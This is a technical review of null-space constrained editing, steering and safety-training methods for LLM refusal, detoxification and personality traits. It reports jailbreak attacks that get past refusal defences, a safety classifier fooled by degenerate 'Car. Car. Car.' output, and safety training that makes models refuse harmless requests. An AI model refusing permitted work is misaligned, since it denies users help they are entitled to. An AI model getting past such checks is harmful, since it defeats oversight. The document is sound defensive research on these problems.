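Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that broken text can easily be mistaken for safe text. In one example, a model asked how to hack a cash machine answers "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier counts this as a success because the answer isn't harmful. The paper calls this *pseudo-detoxification*.

One study tested two editing methods on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. DINM finds the layer where safe and unsafe responses differ most and trains that layer so the model gives the safe response. FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning. Neither uses a null-space constraint. With strong DINM edits, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B avoided this problem. Weaker edits caused less repetition but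 left more unsafe responses.

Dong and colleagues then chose settings that jointly minimised unsafe and repetitive answers, and tested whether repairs survive further repairs. They edited ten unsafe responses one after another and checked all ten after each edit. Llama2-7B was the only model in which failures declined steadily with DINM, as they should if repairs last. Three models became repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and produced more unsafe answers. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after eight edits. These problems appeared within ten edits, whereas AlphaEdit can handle thousands of fact edits.

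A null-space method might last longer. The cache in FORGE's null-space version is meant to stop new repairs from undoing old ones. On GPT-2, that version's bias score also settled at a low, stable level once Hsu and colleagues used more than a very few repair prompts. But FORGE's check after each edit measures only toxicity, so it would also accept repetitive text such as "Car. Car. Car." Suresh and Hariharan found that a model edited with AlphaEdit also produced incoherent text after 2,000 fact edits.

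Repairs may also fail when the same request is made in another language. Dong and colleagues edited models in English and tested them in eight other languages, and most of the improvement did not carry over. The main exception was Qwen2-7B edited with DINM, whose unsafe answers in Chinese fell from 86 to 3 out of 100. An edit that responds only to a narrow set of keys could be especially prone to this failure, because a harmful request in Thai may not activate the same directions as one in English.

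Neither Hsu's nor Dong's team tested durability in the usual way, which is to fine-tune a repaired model on new data and see whether the old behaviour returns.

### The missing test on traits and values

No published study seems to have tested a null-space constrained weight edit on a personality trait or moral value and also measured the effect on the model's other traits. Huang and colleagues tried six methods for changing moral behaviour, counting those in their appendix, and Ripa and Davies tried five for changing moral judgments, but neither group tested AlphaEdit.

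Researchers have shown interest in editing personality despite this omission. *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed the task of changing the traits a model shows when it gives opinions on particular topics. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) made the task harder by prompting a model to show one trait while editing it towards another. Success varied widely across six combinations of traits, so a convincing test needs to cover more than one combination.

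The closest existing result is in *PersonaEdit* (2026), which uses AlphaEdit to adapt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to individual users. In one setting, efficacy rose from 40.2 to 90.3, while generalisation rose only from 42.3 to 62.0. On facts, AlphaEdit's generalisation is usually much closer to its efficacy. The constraint could cause this gap by forcing edits to rely on features specific to each prompt, but personal preferences may also be harder to generalise than facts. These edits also concern a particular user's preferences, so they don't show whether AlphaEdit can change a trait across conversations.

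**A suitable starting point.** Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, already have a weight edit for traits that works without a constraint. They change the matrix that writes each attention block's output, using an update of the form

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\bar s\,q^\top$$

The vector $\bar s$ is a steering vector of length one, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $q$ determines which inputs trigger the edit. $q$ is built from the original matrix's main input directions, with signs chosen so that the average input pushes the output towards the trait.

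They used this to suppress malice (which they call "evil"), hallucination and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a system prompt encouraged each trait. The table gives all three trait scores and MMLU accuracy after each edit.

| Edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 |
| Suppress evil | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Suppress hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
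| Suppress sycophancy | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 | 68.4 |

Suppressing hallucination also reduced the evil score by 69 points and left the MMLU score intact. This helps if someone wants to suppress both traits, but it is a very large spillover that a knowledge test does not detect, so a preservation method has a lot to reduce here. The edited model may have become less willing to follow a system prompt that encourages bad behaviour, which would lower all three scores.

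Replacing $q$ with $Pq$ adds the null-space constraint to this edit. The projector $P$ is computed from the inputs to the matrix being edited. The output direction $\bar s$ stays the same, so any difference must come from which inputs trigger the edit.

Suppose $\mu$ is the average input on which the trait should change and $h$ is some other input. The shift at $h$, relative to the shift at $\mu$, is

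$$\frac{q^\top h}{q^\top\mu}\ \text{ without the projector, and }\ \frac{q^\top Ph}{q^\top P\mu}\ \text{ with it.}$$

The constraint helps at $h$ only if it reduces the absolute value of this ratio. For refusal, $\mu$ comes from harmful requests and may keep much of its length after projection, but for extraversion, $\mu$ comes from ordinary conversation and $q^\top P\mu$ could be close to zero. The edit would then have the same problem as the trait-like key in the earlier toy example.

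**The comparison.** An informative experiment would include refusal, truthfulness, a personality trait such as extraversion, and a moral value such as the importance of keeping promises. For each one, the researchers would compare four versions of the same edit:

- no projector
- a projector built from Wikipedia statements
- a projector built from varied conversations, including the model's own replies
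- a projector that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions

They would adjust $\alpha$ separately for each version until all four changed the target disposition by the same amount on new prompts, so that an edit wouldn't look safer only because it was weaker. They would also try several thresholds.

The main outcome would be how much other traits change, such as the 24 for which Hunter and colleagues wrote questions. Judges should grade full replies without knowing which edit produced them, and a separate check should catch repetition in the replies. The tests should also cover harmless requests that sound risky, obedience to ordinary system prompts, and general ability. The researchers should run each edit in both directions, as described earlier.

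Ripa and Davies's dataset is useful for testing whether an edit to the moral value generalises. It pairs each broad action, such as keeping promises, with ten specific cases. The researchers could build the edit from the broad actions, test it on the specific cases, and use unrelated moral judgments to measure spillover.

If the conversation projector reduces spillover more than the other three versions at equal strength, the constraint works for dispositions and the choice of preserved set matters. Seeing this for refusal but not for extraversion would support the overlap argument. If all four versions cause similar spillover, the problem is probably in what the edit writes, and the next experiment should remove the other traits' directions from $\bar s$.

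The experiment should also include AlphaEdit, with optimised value vectors and several MLP layers, because a result for attention edits may not carry over to MLP edits. As a first step, researchers could compute $q^\top P\mu/q^\top\mu$ for each disposition, which would show how much of the edit survives the projection. This requires no behavioural test, only a sample of conversations and the steering data that Perin and colleagues' method already uses.

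## Null-space constraints in activation steering and safety training

Researchers have had clearer success with AlphaEdit's projection outside weight editing. Two groups have used it in activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, and a third has used it in reinforcement learning. A fourth trains models under a much looser constraint. All four wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often without losing other abilities.

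### AlphaSteer

Ordinary steering adds the same refusal vector $r$ to the hidden state on every prompt, so the model starts refusing harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, made the added vector depend on the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,\Delta h$$

Here $c$ is the steering strength and $\Delta$ is a fixed matrix. The product $\Delta h$ should be close to zero on benign prompts and close to $r$ on malicious ones.

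Let the columns of $H_b$ be hidden states from benign prompts, and those of $H_m$ hidden states from malicious prompts. They play the parts of the preserved set and the edit keys. Sheng and colleagues compute a projector $P$ from $H_bH_b^\top$, just as AlphaEdit does from $K_0K_0^\top$. They then write $\Delta = MP$ and choose $M$ to minimise

$$\|MPH_m - R\|^2 + \lambda\|MP\|^2$$

where $R$ holds one copy of $r$ for each malicious prompt and $\lambda$ is the size penalty. The solution is

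$$\Delta = RH_m^\top P\,(H_mH_m^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

This is AlphaEdit's update with no earlier edits to protect. (The paper writes it with a pseudoinverse, which gives the same matrix.)

Because every column of $R$ is the same vector, the result simplifies further than the paper shows:

$$\Delta h = (q^\top h)\,r$$

The vector $q$ has no component along the protected directions. The score $q^\top h$ should be near one for malicious prompts and near zero for benign ones, so AlphaSteer amounts to a linear detector whose output scales a refusal vector. Perin and colleagues' weight edit has the same form, so AlphaSteer is closely related to the constrained edit proposed in the previous section.

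Sheng and colleagues computed $r$ from 720 malicious prompts by subtracting the mean hidden state when the model complied from the mean when it refused. They took $H_b$ from about 14,000 prompts, mostly ordinary instructions, and $H_m$ from 2,000 malicious prompts. They then steered several middle layers and tested the models on 100 harmful questions, disguised by seven attacks that were not in the malicious sample. Utility is the average of four scores: compliance with harmless requests that sound risky, quality of general replies, and accuracy on two math problem sets. All figures are percentages.

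| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 49.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $r$ on every prompt | 100.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 92.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 20.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $r$ on every prompt | 100.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 24.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | $r$ on every prompt | 99.4 | 2.4 |
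| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.1 | 62.4 |

(The refusal figures average the scores for the seven attacks, because the paper's printed averages for Llama don't match them.)

Llama complied with 92.4% of harmless requests that sound risky without steering, 4.0% with $r$ applied to every prompt, and 91.2% with AlphaSteer. Applying $r$ less strongly would have reduced compliance less, but AlphaSteer also kept utility higher than other steering methods did as refusal rates rose.

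CAST, a cruder method, adds a refusal vector only when the hidden state's cosine similarity with one learned direction crosses a threshold. It scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. In Llama, most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. This is consistent with the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between harmful prompts and mathematics problems, but AlphaSteer's results suggest that the two still differ enough for a constrained method to treat them differently.

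### How much the projector contributes

AlphaSteer doesn't use an absolute threshold. It ranks directions by how heavily benign prompts use them and removes a fixed share from the top, 40% by default. Sheng and colleagues varied this share on Llama, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions:

| Directions removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9 | 78.0 | 42.1 |
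| 10% | 97.9 | 88.4 | 63.4 |
| 40% | 92.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
| 70% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 81.9 | 92.8 | 67.4 |

Removing 1% removes about 41 directions, similar to the few dozen that AlphaEdit's default projector removes. That was far too few here, and utility fell by 25 points. Removing 40% prevented the loss. This is much stronger evidence that the projection itself prevents damage than any of the fact-editing results, where the size penalty prevented most of it.

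The projector matters more here partly because it is AlphaSteer's only source of information about benign prompts, as the rest of the objective uses only malicious ones. A MEMIT-style penalty on the benign states would supply the same information as a soft constraint and might work as well.

In the last row, the model still refused 82% of the harmful requests with 90% of directions removed. Malicious prompts must therefore differ consistently from benign ones even in directions where benign prompts produce little activation. A constrained edit needs this difference to change a conditional behaviour.

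The benign sample had to be large. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, utility fell to 52.9 and the model answered only 58% of the harmless requests. AlphaSteer takes only one hidden state from each prompt, so recording one for every token, as Fang, Tzou and colleagues did, might reduce the number of prompts needed. The sample's range of subjects mattered less than might be expected. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the sample, Llama's mathematics scores stayed about the same and Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91, on a test of only 100 questions.

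Protection for benign prompts came with a weaker response to unfamiliar attacks. Steering still generalised to these attacks, but the effect depended on its strength. On one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama refused none of the requests at a steering strength of 0.4 and 84% at 0.5, the strength used in the main test. The score $q^\top h$ was presumably low for these prompts because they don't resemble the malicious sample.

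In Steer2Edit, an adapted AlphaEdit barely changed refusal. AlphaSteer's results suggest that the null-space constraint is unlikely to be the reason, unless its threshold was very strict. AlphaSteer uses essentially the same formula, and both experiments used ordinary Alpaca instructions as preserved inputs, yet AlphaSteer worked even with a projector that removed 40% of directions. The remaining differences are that AlphaSteer adds a vector already known to cause refusal, acts on several layers, and takes the hidden state as input instead of the MLP key.

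### NullSteer

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to models that take images as well as text. Its method, NullSteer, defends against images altered to make the model comply with harmful requests. On MiniGPT-4, the strongest version of this attack succeeded 53.6% of the time without a defence and 7.3% with NullSteer. Scores on two tests of visual understanding rose slightly, and the model answered harmless requests as often as before. Results on LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL were similar.

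It's less clear that the projection is responsible. ASTRA, a steering method without it, allowed 9.1% of the same attacks and scored 35.8 on one of the visual tests, compared with 36.3 for NullSteer. Utility also stopped improving once Zhu and colleagues used about eight benign examples, whereas AlphaSteer needed more than a thousand. If each example supplies one hidden state, eight examples can protect at most eight directions out of thousands.

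NullSteer's objective has an extra term for the directions that the harmful parts of an image add to the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues describe this term as steering away from those directions, but the printed formula rewards moving towards them. The term seems to matter little, since dropping it raised the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 7.3% to 8.4%.

### Why this doesn't carry over to a standing trait

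AlphaSteer and NullSteer both change a behaviour that occurs only on certain inputs, which a linear detector can identify. For a standing trait such as candour, $H_m$ and $H_b$ would both come from ordinary conversations, so the detector would have no difference to detect.

Sheng and colleagues found that, for new benign prompts on Llama, between 95.9% and 99.3% of the hidden state's squared length lay inside the protected directions, depending on the layer. The projector therefore keeps only 0.7–4.1% of the squared length. This preserves utility very well, but a candour edit would have to act through the same small remainder. This is the closest available measurement of the overlap problem, though it concerns hidden states and not MLP keys.

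A standing trait such as candour also needs this kind of protection less, because it is meant to show on most prompts. Adding $r$ to every prompt ruined the models because refusal is wrong on most prompts, whereas adding a candour vector everywhere is roughly what the editor wants. However, the vector may also carry coldness or carelessness, and AlphaSteer would not remove these, because it adds the whole vector whenever its detector responds. The editor would need to clean up the vector itself, which is an output-side problem.

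Malik and ElSherief used null-space projection on personas only to find their directions, not to protect a preserved set of inputs.

### NSPO: projecting the gradient during reinforcement learning

Steering adds a fixed correction to a finished model, while training changes the weights in many small steps, and the same projection can be applied at each one. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao et al., 2025) introduces NSPO, a method that does this to reduce the *alignment tax*, the loss of general ability that often comes with safety training.

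NSPO builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and a reward model scores them. GRPO computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the reply's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The gradient $\nabla_W\mathcal J$ is the direction in which to change a weight matrix $W$ to make replies with a high advantage more likely.

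Before training, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples, drawn from common-sense, mathematics and programming data, through the original model. They record the inputs $K$ to each layer at every token and compute a projector $P$ from $KK^\top$, discarding directions with eigenvalues above 0.0005. At each training step they replace the gradient with

$$(\nabla_W\mathcal J)\,P$$

Since $PK$ is approximately zero, a step along this gradient leaves the layer's output on the general examples almost unchanged. The paper also proves that a small enough step improves the safety objective, or at least doesn't worsen it.

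The proof assumes that the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can bring back the directions that $P$ removed. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided this by projecting Adam's update instead of the gradient.

Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety data, with a safety classifier as the reward model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful replies fell from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, the hardest of seven safety tests, and from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench. None of seven general-ability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench fell from 34.2% to 16.8%, and the largest loss of ability was 2.9 points on a test of instruction following. W-DOOR, a safety-training method without the projection, reduced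 Qwen's harmful replies on SORRY-Bench further, to 15.0%, but lowered its score on the GSM8K math test from 81.7 to 57.9.

Unlike the AlphaEdit experiments on refusal and toxicity, this one includes a run without the null-space projection. GRPO normally has a KL penalty, which penalizes the model when its predictions move away from the original ones. NSPO drops this penalty, so Niu and colleagues compared three versions. With neither the penalty nor the projection, the model became safe but lost a lot of general ability. With the penalty, it kept its ability but gained much less safety. With the projection, it did well on both.

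The details of the projector hardly mattered. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed Qwen's GSM8K score from 82.2 to 82.0 and its rate of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench from 23.0% to 21.1%. These differences are too small to establish the trade-off between safety and ability that the paper describes. A projector built only from programming data preserved mathematical ability as well as one built from mathematics data, with GSM8K scores of 83.2 and 82.9. CrispEdit's narrow sample gave similarly general protection, so a projector built from warm conversations may not preserve a model's warmth any better than one built from other data.

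None of the fourteen tests directly measured refusals of harmless requests, the side effect most closely related to the behaviour being trained. A safety classifier would not be expected to lower a model's score for refusing too much.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, place the constraint on the model's losses instead of its layers. They choose a few reference losses $L_i$, each measuring how well the model does on a small set of examples of something worth keeping. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to all the weights,

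$$L_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx L_i(\theta)+\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the reference loss. To first order, the loss stays the same if the change is at right angles to $g_i$. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the safety objective.
2. Subtract the part of it that lies along the reference gradients. If the columns of $U$ are those gradients, made orthogonal and scaled to length one, the result is $\tilde g = g - UU^\top g$.
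3. Move the weights along $-\tilde g$.

The reference gradients change as the model changes, so the method recomputes them every 30 steps when training on example replies and every 5 steps when training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that, of all the directions that meet the condition, $-\tilde g$ reduces the safety loss fastest.

The experiment used only two reference losses, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with 200 examples each. The safety data were 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows results after both kinds of training in sequence. In the first two rows, higher scores mean safer responses to harmful requests. The other rows give scores for short factual questions (SimpleQA), instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and robustness to misleading wording (AdvGLUE).

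| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Safety training | With projection | Llama3.1-8B: original | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (toxic part) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
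| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

The projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction following and a bit more than half of Llama's, but it also lowered Llama's safety somewhat. The paper reports that the average gain on Qwen rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, which makes the improvement look broader than it is. This figure averages relative changes, so small changes in very low scores have a large effect. The recovery on SimpleQA from 0.5 to 3.0 accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points.

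In further runs, the projection did little to protect an ability that had no reference loss. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on preference pairs and protected only helpfulness, the SimpleQA score was 1.9, compared with 1.6 without any projection. Protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2. The gradients also had to be recomputed during training, because the score fell to 1.5 when they were computed only once at the start.

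A reference loss can protect performance on tasks unlike those in its reference data. Replacing both reference sets with 200 grade-school arithmetic problems and training on example replies brought the SimpleQA score back up from 0.8 to 3.4, although the arithmetic problems contain none of the facts needed for SimpleQA. Perhaps the safety data, which consist of refusals, taught the model to decline questions in general, and a loss on almost any kind of direct answer counteracts that.

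As with NSPO, the tests leave out excessive refusal. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest.

### How much each constraint forbids

NSPO and orthogonal gradient projection both remove part of a gradient, but they forbid very different amounts. Take one weight matrix, and let $k_t$ be its input at token $t$ of the reference examples. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the reference loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. An update $\Delta$ to the matrix changes the loss, to first order, by

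$$\sum_t g_t^\top\,\Delta k_t$$

The null-space constraint requires $\Delta k_t = 0$ at every token, so each term vanishes separately. The loss constraint requires only that the sum of the terms over all the model's matrices be zero. The output may therefore change at every token, as long as the changes don't affect the loss or their effects on it cancel out. If both constraints use the same examples, any update that exactly satisfies the null-space constraint also satisfies the loss constraint, but many updates satisfy only the loss constraint.

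The second MLP matrix in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Protecting 1,000 input directions imposes 1,000 × 4,096 conditions, or about four million, on that matrix alone. By comparison, two reference losses impose two conditions on all eight billion weights.

The stricter constraint, $\Delta k_t = 0$, keeps a layer's output the same however large the update becomes, as long as the layer's inputs stay the same. The loss constraint holds only for small steps because it ignores the curvature of the loss, and small errors add up over a training run. CrispEdit, which limits that curvature on a sample of text, falls between the two.

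Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with GPM, a continual-learning method that, much like NSPO, keeps updates away from the main input directions of each layer. They trained Qwen on example replies. IFEval scores were 57.3 with plain training, 61.9 with GPM and 63.0 with their method, and SimpleQA scores were 0.8, 1.1 and 3.6. Safety was about the same with GPM and their method. Their looser constraint therefore preserved at least as much capability as GPM's, though the result also depends on how they chose GPM's sample and cut-off.

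### Trait training with reference losses

The looser constraint suits a standing trait better because it lets the output change on every ordinary prompt, so the overlap between edited and preserved inputs no longer blocks the edit. Only a measurement must stay fixed, such as how strongly the model prefers a warm reply to an equally candid cold one. Training for candour could then change the model's reply to a weak poem without making it colder.

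A loss constraint also covers indirect routes, because the gradient of a loss on the model's replies accounts for all the later layers. Such routes let Nadaf's models become misaligned with almost no writing along the persona directions. Nadaf suggests, but did not try, calculating which weight changes would move the hidden state along a persona direction, which is a constraint of the same kind.

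Protecting the 24 traits that Hunter and colleagues studied would take 24 reference losses, or fewer if the target is among them. That is a small number of constraints, but each reference gradient contains one number for every weight being trained. For an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, 24 gradients would fill 384 gigabytes. Training small LoRA adapters instead, as Persona Cartography did, would make the gradients small enough to store easily. As with output directions, if the gradient for candour overlaps with those for many other traits, removing the overlaps could leave little of it.

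Such a constraint would still leave a lot unprotected. A reference loss is an average, so the model could become warmer towards one group of users and colder towards another without changing the average. Preventing this would require separate losses for the situations that matter most, such as conversations with users in distress. Traits without a reference loss would have no reliable protection, and some of the more worrying side effects in Persona Cartography fell outside the Big Five.

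Retraining those adapters with reference losses would be a first test that takes little compute. The researchers should constrain only some of the other traits and measure all of them. If the unconstrained traits change as much as before, the method protects only the traits it constrains. If they change less, a few reference losses may be enough to preserve much of a model's character.
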